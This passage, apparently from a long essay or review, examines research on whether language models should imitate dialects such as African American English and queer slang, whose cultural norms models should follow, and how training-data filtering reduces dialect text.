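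An assistant offered help with every question, but participants saw only the opening words of its reply. These were in standard English for one video and in the participant's own variety for the other. "Of course, I think it's..." became "Fa sho, I feel like it's..." for AAE speakers, and "Hi there" became "Hi diva" for users of queer slang. Participants then chose whether to accept the answer unseen or work it out themselves. The researchers told them that accepting a right answer would earn points and accepting a wrong one would lose points. Reliance was the share of answers a person accepted.

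The analysis covered only the 399 AAE speakers and 406 users of queer slang who said that one assistant "definitely" used their variety and the other did "not at all". The figures in brackets in the table are Cohen's d, for which values around 0.2 are usually considered small.

| Measure | AAE speakers | Users of queer slang |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted from the standard assistant | 72.0% | 71.2% |
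| Answers accepted from the other assistant | 68.4% | 68.7% |
| Share who preferred the standard assistant | 70% | About half |
| Trust | Higher for standard (0.19) | No clear difference |
| Satisfaction | Higher for standard (0.20) | No clear difference |
| Frustration | Lower with standard (0.22) | Lower with standard (0.25) |
| Social presence (a sense of human warmth and contact) | No clear difference | Higher for slang (0.23) |

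The paper's abstract suggests that both groups relied more on the standard assistant, but the difference among users of queer slang could be due to chance. Among AAE speakers, the difference was statistically significant but tiny, at one extra accepted answer in about 28 questions, although their stated preference for the standard assistant was much stronger.

Hiding the answers was sensible because it meant participants could react only to the wording. The experiment also recorded both what people did and what they said they liked. But greater reliance is not a benefit in itself, and an assistant that makes people slightly more careful may serve them better.

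The wording also put the AAE assistant at a disadvantage. "Fa sho" opened five of its ten replies. GPT-4 wrote the phrases, and the researchers kept those that at least four out of five checkers identified as AAE from a list of dialects. The checkers could be of any background. This method favours phrases that are easy to recognise, which may be the most exaggerated ones. Some translations also changed the meaning. For example, "fairly certain" became "kinda certain", which gives people a reason to accept fewer answers whatever they think of AAE.

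Most importantly, the participants never wrote anything to the assistant, and the questions were in standard English. The experiment therefore shows how people react when an unfamiliar assistant uses their variety unprompted, not how they would react if they had written in AAE first or asked for it.

### Whole conversations

Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025), in *Finding A Voice*, tested longer exchanges. They had three models rewrite the chatbot's turns in 100 ten-turn conversations, from fields such as health care, education and shopping, in light, medium or heavy AAE. Twelve university students who used AAE regularly rated these versions and a standard English one. The standard version did best overall and was clearly ahead on trustworthiness and suitability for the role.

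The students rated light and medium AAE about as inoffensive as standard English. They rated heavy AAE worse, probably because it relied on spellings that imitate pronunciation, with more than three per turn. Some students also noticed that most of the models sounded like a young man, although the models were instructed to write as a middle-aged African American woman.

The results were different when eight students rated audio versions of the chatbot. Their favourite combined an African American voice with standard wording. They rated it higher than a standard American voice on measures such as how similar the chatbot seemed to them and how much they wanted to talk to it. The gains were modest and the group was very small, but the result suggests that people can enjoy hearing a familiar voice without wanting a machine to copy their grammar.

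This study shares a weakness with the video experiment. The human side of each conversation was in standard English, so a chatbot doctor might use AAE with a patient who had not used it.

Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues came closer to real use in *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025). They asked 13 Black Americans to write some gossip as if texting a best friend, then had ChatGPT continue it in the same style. One participant gave the result an "A for effort". Another found it "almost disrespectful" and compared it to the way Black characters talked in films from the 1970s. Two others wanted such tools to be able to use more AAE. The researchers recruited partly through the lead author's own networks, and most participants had degrees. The interviews therefore show the range of opinion but not how common each view is.

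### When would people want AAE?

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans whether they want a model to write the way they do. Their survey described uses such as a work assistant, a customer service chatbot, an online course and autocomplete for emails or text messages. For each, participants could choose always standard English, always AAE, automatic matching, a setting they controlled, or no preference.

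Most answers favoured either standard English or a user setting. Participants leaned towards standard English for email and were more accepting of automatic matching for text messages. Sandoval and colleagues conclude that Black Americans want, at a minimum, the option of AAE on demand. That is a fair reading of the survey, and it is compatible with the video experiment, which gave participants no choice.

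The same team asked 228 Black Americans to judge AAE written by GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral. The models received examples of real AAE and then continued tweets or transcribed interviews. On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT-4o mini's interview continuations scored 1.01 for sounding like something a Black American would say, while the real continuations scored 0.39. Participants mostly disagreed that the models' texts were mocking. The main exception was Llama 3's tweet continuations, which scored 0.14 for mockery, compared with −0.79 for the real tweets.

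The researchers take this as evidence that models can write credible AAE, but the evidence is weakened because the human texts were a poor basis for comparison. The interviews contained awkward transcription marks, and participants tended to disagree that the real tweets had any AAE features. A model that scores higher than real speech may also be exaggerating the dialect, as Sandoval and colleagues acknowledge.

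Even so, these ratings are much more favorable than the comments on "Fa sho". Better examples probably explain some of the difference. It may also matter that the models were continuing a Black speaker's own words instead of addressing one. Autocomplete drafts the user's own text message, so standard English gives them wording they would not choose. When a chatbot uses AAE in its own replies, it can look like a claim to belong to the community.

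### Speakers of other varieties

Among German dialect speakers, too, more see a use for a model that understands their dialect than for one that answers in it. *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages in 2023. For voice assistants, 71 per cent thought it would be useful to have their dialect understood, but only 48 per cent thought it would be useful to get answers in dialect. For chatbots, the figures were 52 and 34 per cent.

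Spellcheckers were especially unpopular, with 59 per cent against and 25 per cent in favour. Several people wanted to spell exactly as they spoke, and said a spellchecker would push them towards an arbitrary standard version of their dialect. A tool meant to support a dialect could thus create the same pressure to conform within it that standard English creates for speakers of other varieties.

Opinions varied by region. Speakers of Low German, which is officially recognised as a language, were more interested than other Germans and Austrians in spellcheckers and in chatbots that answer in their language. The survey used a convenience sample, and 35 per cent of respondents were active in preserving their dialect. Excluding them hardly changed which tools were most popular.

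Blaschke and colleagues also cite a survey of 37 creole speakers, in which those who were highly proficient in the local prestige language were less interested in technology for their creole. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense. Most speakers of German dialects read standard German easily, so a reply in dialect gives them much less practical help than it would give someone who struggles with the standard language.

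Comparable surveys for Indian, Nigerian or Singaporean English would be valuable, since their hundreds of millions of speakers are in a different position from Black Americans or Bavarians. The closest evidence is the judgement in *DialectLLM* that models should leave out much dialect grammar. For example, the project's reviewers all agreed that people often use "like" as a filler but models should not.

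They were more willing to accept local words and spellings. An earlier method for producing Irish English generated "Thou have any tips", which Irish reviewers considered archaic. The new version kept most of the grammar standard but used the spelling "organise" and the term "hot press" for a linen closet. Speakers of many national varieties may prefer this to a reply full of unusual grammar.

Models may also imitate the wrong variety, for example by using Nigerian Pidgin when a text should be in Nigerian English. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026), a discussion among scholars of world Englishes, one scholar noted that people often confuse the two as well, and saw even this mistake as a step towards visibility. A Nigerian lawyer who needed a formal letter would probably find the mistake harder to accept.

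### Reasons for refusing

Some objections to imitation would disappear if models imitated people more accurately. One user of queer slang pointed out that even people who use it "don't talk like that constantly". Inaccurate imitation partly explains this kind of exaggeration, as well as the increase in stereotyping when GPT-3.5 imitated users.

Other objections would remain even if the imitation were perfect. The model has to guess who the user is, and one interview participant said that ChatGPT's attempt at AAE felt like "making a lot of assumptions". Another objection is that the variety belongs to its speakers. A participant in the video experiment disliked the idea of an AI using AAE, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black". Basoah and colleagues suggest that using such a variety implies belonging to the group that speaks it, which a machine cannot do. On this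 view, a more convincing imitation might be more objectionable.

Many people also thought that standard English suited the job. AAE speakers praised the standard assistant as easy to understand in 15.6 per cent of their comments and mentioned its formality in 11.6 per cent. One person said it sounded "like an actual AI". Another said that the AAE assistant seemed not to know "proper English", which is a judgement about AAE itself.

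Explicit complaints about disrespect appeared in only 1.4 per cent of comments from AAE speakers and 5.3 per cent of those from users of queer slang. But the queer slang users were also more enthusiastic, expressing positive emotions in 32 per cent of their comments. One participant wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" An even split in preferences can therefore hide strong feelings on both sides, which is a good reason to offer a choice instead of seeking the best default for everyone.

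The way people talk to each other doesn't clearly support imitation either. Kou and colleagues draw on accommodation theory, which studies how people adjust their speech to one another. People often shift towards the other person's way of speaking to win approval, but mainly when that person's variety has higher status. They may keep to their own variety even when they could switch. For example, a white doctor who understood a Black patient's AAE perfectly would not normally start speaking it.

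### Does stigma explain the preference?

A critic could reply that these preferences are a product of prejudice. If schools and employers have treated AAE as bad English for generations, it is unsurprising that some speakers think a machine sounds smarter without it. Philosophers call preferences "adaptive" when people form them by adjusting to limited options. The political theorist Jon Elster illustrated the idea with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

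The interviews offer some support for this. One woman said that constant correction makes Black people feel that their way of speaking is "incorrect". Another described using Grammarly to sound "a little bit more intelligent" and "like a Caucasian person", though she rejected the idea that American and white mean the same thing. Finch and colleagues suggest a milder explanation, that people are used to standard English because technology has nearly always used it, and they might come to like other varieties with more exposure.

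The objection applies better to some reasons than to others. Someone who prefers standard English because AAE is "improper" holds a false belief about language. Someone who wants a standard cover letter because employers may discriminate is responding sensibly to a real but unjust danger. Someone who says that AAE belongs to Black people and not to a chatbot holds that preference because they value AAE, though stigma may have made them more protective of it.

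Weak evidence from Switzerland also suggests that stigma is not the whole explanation. Swiss German dialects have high prestige, and 87 per cent of the Swiss respondents wanted voice assistants to understand these dialects. But Blaschke and colleagues report a greater wish for chatbots that answer in dialect only among Low German speakers. The survey had just 46 Swiss respondents, so it could easily have missed a difference.

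Even if a preference is adaptive, that alone does not justify a developer in overriding it. Giving AAE replies to people who asked for standard English, to free them from prejudice, would be condescending. It would also leave them to face the consequences if an employer or teacher disapproved. A better response is to reduce the pressure behind the preference, for instance by ensuring that screening tools do not mark AAE down, and to keep asking what people want as conditions change. The objection does show that a survey result should not become a permanent reason to leave AAE out.

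### Access to the standard

American teachers have debated a similar problem for half a century. In 1974 the Conference on College Composition and Communication, an association of college writing teachers, adopted a resolution affirming students' right to the language varieties they grew up with and rejecting the idea that one American dialect is superior. In a 1988 essay, the educator Lisa Delpit argued that schools should openly teach the rules of what she called the culture of power, including its language, because middle-class children learn them at home and other children may never learn them unless they are taught. She also wanted teachers to value the language that pupils already had.

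The literacy scholar April Baker-Bell objects in *Linguistic Justice* (2020) that teaching Black students to switch to standard English leaves the prejudice against their speech intact and makes them responsible for avoiding it. This is a strong argument about what schools and employers should change, but it is less helpful to someone who has to send an application tomorrow.

Several interview participants saw AI tools as a means of access. One said the tools helped Black people "confidently communicate" around the world. Another thought they could help applicants get initial consideration, perhaps by getting them past an automated reviewer, and described how her immigrant parents used autocorrect to deal with business suppliers. A writing assistant can let a person send a letter in standard English without first mastering it, but a person who only receives finished text may remain dependent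 on the tool.

The same people resented corrections they had not asked for. Autocorrect garbled their messages to friends, and spellcheckers underlined their names as mistakes without explanation. One man worried that children would learn from AI that there is only one way to speak. Both sides of the education debate could accept a tool that makes changes only when the writer wants them and explains that a particular reader may expect them.

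### What follows for each task

The most consistent finding is that speakers want to be understood. This holds in the interviews and among German dialect speakers, including many who do not want replies in dialect. Misunderstandings also cause practical problems. In an example from *DialectLLM*, a British customer who asks a shopping assistant for red pants wants underwear, but an assistant that assumes American English will order trousers. Developers have a duty to avoid such errors even when speakers prefer standard replies.

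A preference for standard English does not excuse unfair judging either, since a person may want a chatbot to answer in standard English and still object when a screening tool scores their own AAE as a sign of low ability. None of these studies asked people how a model should judge them, but the demand for equal scores does not depend on a survey. If some people choose standard English because they fear being marked down, fairer judging would also let them choose more freely.

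The interviews support the rule that a model editing someone's writing should change only what the writer asks it to, since the same person may want standard English in a job application and no changes to a message to a friend. The rule also suits autocomplete.

For replies, the evidence supports clear standard English as a reasonable default for most users who read it comfortably, with other varieties available on request. The default could include local spelling and vocabulary when the user's variety is known. Automatic matching is riskier than a setting the user controls, because people may dislike it and the model has to guess their variety. The best of the 17 models tested for *DialectLLM* identified the right national variety only about 70 per cent of the time, and accuracy for Canadian English averaged below 40 per cent.

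Even if a model should understand a variety, it does not have to imitate it, because a plain reply in the standard language already serves most speakers equally well. A standard reply also keeps the model from writing as if it belonged to the speakers' group. The exception is users who cannot comfortably read the standard language. Some speakers of Nigerian Pidgin, for example, may be able to fully use only a reply in Pidgin, in which case the model must write Pidgin well to serve them equally.

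## Whose norms should a model follow, and who decides?

A developer who wants a model to respect Indian norms must first decide which Indians to follow. "Kindly do the needful" is normal in the office English of educated professionals, but it is not typical of the country as a whole, since only about one Indian in ten reported speaking English in the 2011 census. An individual professional may dislike the phrase and prefer "please". So "Indian norms" could mean the national average, the usage of an educated minority or the habits of the person typing, and a model cannot always follow all three.

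The choice of norms matters more for advice than for wording. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users in ten countries. In one, a woman who married six months ago asks what to do because her husband and both families expect her to give up her job and she does not want to. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (favouring the group) to 5 (favouring the individual). Across all ten dilemmas, the average score was 4.23 when the request named no country, and adding one sentence saying that the user was from India lowered it to 3.05.

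Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models are still too individualist, by an average of 0.76 points compared with the World Values Survey. That figure deserves little weight, because the study infers views on arranged marriage from a survey question about divorce, and it places Nigeria at exactly 1 and Japan at exactly 5 on that question. By the paper's definition of the scale, those scores are possible only if every Nigerian respondent gave the most disapproving answer and every Japanese respondent gave the most approving one. Even an accurate national average would not settle what a model should tell a woman who has said she wants to keep her job.

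### Countries, averages and minorities

Researchers usually sort people by country because surveys do. Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, tested how much variation this hides within India. They asked five people from each of five regions 611 questions about everyday customs, and recorded an answer for a region only if at least four of the five agreed. All five regions had an answer to 132 questions, and the answer was the same in every region for 52 of these (39 per cent). The usual gift for new parents, for example, was jewellery in the north, bangles in the south and clothes in the east and west.

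Twenty-five people recruited online cannot represent India's 1.4 billion, and the comparison was strict enough to count "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers. But people within each region already agreed on the 132 questions, so the 39 per cent figure leaves out customs that vary from family to family. The study also had eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose between the regions' answers without knowing which region each came from. They picked northern and central answers 30 to 40 per cent more often than expected. A developer that added "Indian culture" to a model could therefore replace an American default with a north Indian one.

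Region is only one of the divisions within a country. *DOSA* (2024), a dataset of culturally important objects from different Indian states, names others, including gender and caste. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2024) points out that people often belong to more than one culture. It is hard to avoid treating a country as a single culture, though. The same paper does so when it illustrates the need for better tests with a teaching tool that fails in "India's collectivist society".

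An average can hide a minority completely. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a made-up example with two groups of equal size, in which 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other prefer option A. A model that gets the groups exactly the wrong way round still predicts the right overall figure:

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5

If the groups were men and women, and the question was whether a wife should give up her job, the model would match the national average exactly but attribute men's views to women.

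### Guessing who the user is

A model that knows nothing about a user will sometimes offend. Stanford HAI's *The Challenge of Aligning AI ChatBots* (2024) gives the example of a Muslim user who asked a chatbot to finish a sentence about going out with friends to drink, and it answered "whiskey". Developers may therefore be tempted to let a model infer users' backgrounds from available clues. Models already react to such clues. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026), researchers varied details such as the shopping site a user mentioned, then had models interpret expressions such as "evening". The more clues a conversation contained, the more the answers differed by country.

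Names are a common clue to a user's culture, because people sign their emails and some chatbots store users' names. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, gave models 900 first names from 30 countries, along with questions about food, clothing and traditions, and counted how often the suggestions leaned towards one culture. Adding a name raised the average rate from 0.1 to 5 per cent for clothing and from 6.1 to 9.8 per cent for traditions. These averages are modest, but when several countries shared a name, suggestions tended to lean towards the culture better represented in text. For "Maria", the rate was 11.5 per cent for Mexico and only 3 per cent for Brazil, although Maria is the most common woman's name in Brazil.

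Names also identify some groups much better than others. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), four models guessed people's ethnicity from their names alone, and were right 93.5 per cent of the time for Arab names but 45.8 per cent for Black names. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six ways of conveying a user's identity to seven models, and found that the choice of method could change a study's conclusions about bias.

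A model that recognises someone's background does not always treat them differently. *Invisible Filters* (2025) found that signs of caste and region in Indian names had no significant effect on how four models scored interview transcripts. The risk of different treatment is probably greater in open-ended advice, where the model fills in more of the details.

Even a correct guess about a user's background can be intrusive. Someone who signs an email with a Muslim name has not asked for advice suited to Muslims, and may not want a company to keep a guess about their religion. A model can avoid most of these problems by relying on what users choose to tell it, and by asking about their background when the answer would change its advice. Matching the British spelling in a user's message is much less sensitive, because it requires no conclusion about who the user is.

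### Three kinds of pluralism

Knowing who the user is would still leave open what a model should do when people disagree. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three possibilities. An "Overton" model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. (The name comes from the Overton window, a term in politics for the ideas that the public considers acceptable.) A "steerable" model answers faithfully from a perspective that somebody has given it. A "distributional" model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would:

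P(model gives answer y to question x) ≈ P(member of group G gives answer y to question x)

The woman whose family wants her to leave her job would get quite different replies from the three.

| Form | What she would receive | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | The case for keeping the job, for leaving it and for a compromise | A way to decide which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable | Advice based on the values she names | A stated perspective, and limits on which ones to allow |
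| Distributional | One answer, drawn at random in the population's proportions | A population, and data on what its members would advise |

A range of answers would suit someone who had not made up her mind, but this woman has already said what she wants. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is some evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it, subject to restrictions such as safety. Obeying the husband might qualify just because enough people agree with it, and giving that option equal space could create a false balance. The researchers suggest showing how much support each answer has, but in this case that could add majority opinion to the pressure from her family.

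A steerable model does better the more she tells it. If she writes that her faith matters to her and that she hopes to stay married, the model can look for ways for her to keep the job that respect both. If the only perspective she specifies is a nationality, the model has to construct an "Indian view", and such broad labels tend to hide differences among the people they describe. Her husband can steer the model too, and if he asks for the most persuasive traditional argument that his wife should obey him, a perfectly steerable model will write it.

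Matching a population works worst here. Suppose 60 per cent of the reference population would tell her to leave her job. The model would then tell six out of ten women in her position to leave and the other four to stay, purely by chance. Choosing working women as the reference population instead of all Indians might reverse the proportions. Sorensen and colleagues intend this form mainly for tasks such as simulating a population or piloting a survey, and acknowledge that it would reproduce common but harmful opinions.

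Less is at stake with wording, since an unexpected "kindly" does no harm. A model polishing an office email could offer versions with "kindly" and "please", follow an instruction to keep the Indian style, or use each word as often as Indian office workers do. The last option would at least prevent training from turning a majority preference into a near-universal habit. But it would not suit a user who prefers one of the words, so the user's stated wish should come first here too.

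Researchers have paid little attention to whether a model covers the range of views inside a community. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 studies that specified both a form of pluralism and a human population to measure it against. None tested Overton pluralism for a particular country or subgroup.

### Asking people what they prefer

All three forms depend on knowing what people think, and the usual sources draw on a narrow range of people. Mihalcea and colleagues cite a 2018 report that 75 per cent of the workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a popular platform for labelling data, were in the United States and 16 per cent in India.

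Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited more widely for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries described their values and then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants decided for themselves what made an answer good, whereas most preference projects give people a definition.

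Participants mostly agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed about how important it was for a model to align with their values, and those ratings averaged 54 and varied widely. Model rankings also differed by region. A Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa. These shifts may partly be noise, since rankings based on only 100 people were unstable. In the American sample, the most popular model had a 45 per cent chance of being someone's favourite out of four, compared with 25 per cent for a random pick, so no single model would have been the favourite of most people.

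PRISM repeatedly simulated a small group of participants choosing one model for everybody, then measured how well others liked the choice. When 100 white Americans chose, average satisfaction in the full American sample appeared slightly higher than when a representative 100 chose. A developer who looked only at that average would have preferred the all-white panel, even though its choices left non-white participants worse off.

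The dataset spans 75 countries, but all participants used English, and the sample leans white, Western and educated. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) covered fewer countries in more depth, surveying 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India with nationally representative samples and in local languages. Participants chose between four answers to each of 20 everyday requests. The researchers had selected three of the answers to differ in values, such as one that appealed to tradition, one that was secular and one in between. Preferences varied widely within every country. When the researchers gave the same requests to 21 models in English, the answers clustered at the secular, individualistic end and matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

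The true mismatch may be smaller, because the main analysis excludes every case in which someone chose the fourth answer, an ordinary response from a Llama model. This removes many of the choices made by people who were content with a default answer.

The study's more lasting point is that people can choose only from the answers they are offered. A grieving user might want a reply that draws on faith, but if all four options are secular, the data will not show that preference. On average, only 15 per cent of the sets of four ordinary model answers included a traditional one. Asking one model to write four answers with diverse values raised the share to 60 per cent. Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Developers can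 train models on the dataset, although the researchers do not recommend optimising a model for any one set of values.

Community Alignment includes no African country, and neither it nor PRISM was designed to compare varieties of English. A Nigerian participant in PRISM could reveal a preference about abortion or religion, but nobody asked whether a model should leave "my dear" in a message. Hiring more diverse labellers may not be enough. Stanford HAI quotes the researcher Michael Ryan as saying that labellers often come from Southeast Asia, even though alignment steers many models towards Western values. This may be because labellers apply the company's instructions instead of their own taste.

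### Norms within one country

In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' answers were closer to those of some groups of Americans than others. They gave 11 models 400 rules of thumb about social and moral behaviour, taken from sources such as advice columns and Reddit. For each rule, they asked what share of people would agree with it, with five possible answers from under 1 per cent to over 90 per cent. They compared the models' answers with those collected from 100 crowd workers in 2019 and 2020, when 50 of the workers judged each rule. They measured a model's distance from a group as the number of steps between its answer and the group's most common answer.

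All 11 models were closest to people under 40, and eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000. The paper concludes that models reflect the views of younger, wealthier adults. Its evidence about wealth is mixed, since the other three models, GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini, were closest to people earning less than $30,000.

The sample is also too small to show much about age or income, because dividing 100 people into bands leaves few in each. The annotators agreed with one another only about as much as chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). With so little agreement, one or two people can decide a group's most common answer. The study also asked annotators what other people would think, not what they thought themselves. It is better evidence of how hard it is to identify "American norms" than of whose norms the models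 follow.

### Consulting the public

Companies have also asked the public about general principles. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes a consultation of 1,000 demographically representative Americans in June 2023. OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", meaning it would consider the results and respond to them but did not have to adopt them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a project led by Anthropic, went further and trained a model on principles gathered from the public. The model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on a developer's principles, and it did equally well in language and mathematics.

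OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the views of more than 1,000 people worldwide with the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The company reports that people largely agreed with the document and says it made some changes where they did not. It also released data from about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, who ranked answers and proposed criteria for good ones. OpenAI presents the data as a way to study disagreement and does not claim that they identify one correct answer.

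Consultations on this scale cannot represent minorities within countries. A thousand people from 19 countries is about 53 per country, so a community that makes up 2 per cent of a population would have about one participant. General agreement with an existing document is also weak evidence that it reflects people's norms, because people may accept a text they would not have written themselves.

Larger samples would not solve everything, because resembling a community is different from being chosen to speak for it. The people of India did not choose the members of a survey sample and cannot replace them, however closely the sample resembles the population. The company also still writes the questions and decides what to do with the answers. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their own project when they write that participation "requires being asked and being heard". A consultation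 would carry more weight if the company had to explain publicly why it rejected a result, and if it asked dissenters within a community as well as the people who usually speak for it.

### When a norm harms someone

In another of Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas, a user has had severe anxiety for almost a year and a doctor has recommended therapy, but the user's family says that seeking help would bring shame. Advice that followed the family's norm could endanger the user. Following writing norms can also do harm. Indian families who advertise for a bride or groom often state the caste they want, so a model that followed this convention would produce text that many other Indians find degrading.

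One policy is to have models uphold a minimum set of rights everywhere. A model would then tell the anxious user that therapy is a legitimate choice and explain how to get urgent help, whatever the family believes. It is hard to decide which rights to include, because a set limited to protection from serious danger and persecution leaves most family disputes open, while a broad set imposes the company's moral views on everyone.

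Another policy is to defer to the user. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that a model which followed only the instructions it considered good for society would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Deference respects a wife's choice whether she wants to keep her job or leave it. It fails when someone other than the user would be harmed, as when her husband asks for help pressuring her.

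Local law is public, and in a democracy voters can remove the people who make it, which no company's consultation can offer. But no law settles what the wife should do about her job, and some laws persecute people, such as those that punish same-sex relationships. A company may have to obey a law to operate in a country, but it can still be open about the effect. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI promises to mark each answer from which it has left something out because of the law.

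The child-safety criteria for China in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) combine useful local knowledge with political restriction. They penalise answers that give a suicidal child an American crisis line, or that don't take into account that grandparents are often the main carers. They also penalise coaching a child to defy or confront parents. This makes sense in a quarrel about homework, but the penalty could be dangerous if a parent is violent. Finally, they penalise editorialising about Tibet or Tiananmen, a rule that may keep a child out of trouble at school but also uses a safety test to enforce political silence.

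Critics of local norms say that following them is relativism, the view that a practice is right wherever people accept it. Their strongest argument is that people who consult a machine about a family conflict may have nobody else to turn to. If the model follows the norms around them, a wife who asks for help will get the same advice her husband and both families have already given her. Women will then receive support mainly in places where they need it least. Majority support in a survey does not justify such advice, because a majority cannot consent on behalf of the person harmed. The wife also belongs to the culture as much as her husband does, so treating her wishes as foreign takes his side.

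Developers also face the opposite charge, that they impose their own culture on others. A few companies, mostly American, now advise people in nearly every country, and most of those people have no say over the companies or their regulators. Advice to put oneself first can ruin someone who relies on relatives for housing, childcare and support in old age, and the company suffers none of the harm. Appeals to universal values also have a colonial history. In 1947, the American Anthropological Association asked how the planned Universal Declaration of Human Rights could avoid expressing only the values of Western Europe and America. When the United Nations adopted the declaration a year later, much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule.

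That history is a reason to keep the floor narrow, but it does not make rights a purely Western idea. Hansa Mehta, an Indian delegate, is credited with changing "all men" to "all human beings" in the declaration's first article. Indians have also campaigned against caste discrimination for generations.

Both charges are easier to answer if a model treats a norm as a fact about the user's situation rather than an authority over them. The wife may need to know that she could lose both families' support if she refuses openly, or that an older relative might be a good go-between. This information is useful whatever she decides, and advice written for an American household would probably omit it. But the model has no reason to tell her that she ought to obey because most people in her country think so.

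This suggests that a model should first protect users and third parties from serious harm, and then serve the user's own aims. Local norms help to explain the likely consequences, and local law limits what a company can offer without determining what advice is good. The model could then help the husband discuss the matter with his wife, but not help him cut off her income.

The marriage advertisement remains difficult because the user wants it, it is generally legal and it puts nobody in immediate danger. A company could reasonably let its model write the advertisement or have it decline. Before choosing a rule, the company should hear from Dalits, whom the caste system ranks lowest, and from the families who place such advertisements. It should then publish the rule it chooses.

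## How can training and product design be changed?

A company that has chosen which norms to respect must then build them into its model or the product around it. No single fix is enough, because the narrowing of norms builds up throughout training. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) compared how models handle standard American English and AAE at each stage, from splitting text into tokens to the finished model's answers, and found gaps at every one. Models as recent as GPT-5.5 still reasoned less accurately about problems written in AAE than about the same problems in standard English.

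### Learning from text

Text in AAE is rare in the collections that developers train on. The usual figure comes from *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), which examined 12 open collections and found that between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of documents were in AAE. The lowest share was in RedPajama and the highest in its successor, RedPajama-v2, which applies little filtering. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages and served as a baseline, had 0.0009 per cent, or about nine documents in a million. Companies do not publish the collections behind their leading models, so outsiders cannot repeat the count on them.

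The count is rough. An automatic classifier, trained on tweets and census data on the neighbourhoods they came from, labelled each document. Three annotators who speak AAE then checked a sample from C4, one of the collections. They found features of AAE in 45 per cent of the texts that the classifier rated 50 to 60 per cent likely to be AAE, but in only 23 per cent of those it rated 90 per cent or more. Many of the false hits were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The true share in C4 may therefore be even lower, although the classifier could also miss AAE inside documents that are mostly in standard English.

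Deas and colleagues compare these shares with the make-up of the American population. That is a demanding standard, because not all African Americans use AAE and those who do often write public web pages in standard English. But the filters clearly reduce AAE's share further. C4's developers removed every page containing a word from a block list of obscene and sexual terms. Based on the paper's counts, this removed about 8 per cent of all documents and 37 per cent of those the classifier had labelled as AAE. The researchers also ran 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality on texts from RedPajama-v2, and 13 were more likely to discard AAE than the English of white Americans.

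A filter can do this without anyone intending it. A program that checks whether a page is in English may fail to recognise a dialect as English. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes this problem for minority dialects in general. It also reports that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and similar text favour writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas. But in tests by Deas and colleagues, two of the three filters that did not disfavour AAE also used Wikipedia as a model of good text. Developers have to test each filter, because they cannot guess its effect from how it was built.

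The obvious remedy is to loosen the filters, which may harm models less than developers have assumed. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared strict and relaxed filtering of the same pool of web text. A standard English filter left 28 per cent of the pool, and a fuller set of filters left 13 per cent. The paper concludes that pretraining is surprisingly resilient to text that developers usually throw away. It did not measure performance on dialects, so it does not show that looser filters would help speakers of AAE. The C4 block list also removed many offensive and stereotyped texts, by design, and a developer who dropped it would need another way to handle them.

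Most of the 16 filters favoured transcripts of everyday AAE conversation over tweets and song lyrics, but filters can only keep what is online, and such transcripts are scarce there. Deas and colleagues therefore put more weight on the choice of sources than on filtering. They recommend that developers make that choice with AAE speakers, particularly for models meant for medicine or law.

Yang's results suggest that models learn less about AAE from standard English than one might expect. For nine base models, Yang calculated how training on each text would change the model. The changes from an AAE problem and its standard English version were less similar than the changes from two unrelated standard English texts. This implies that training on one variety only partly benefits the other, which is a reason to include both in the training data.

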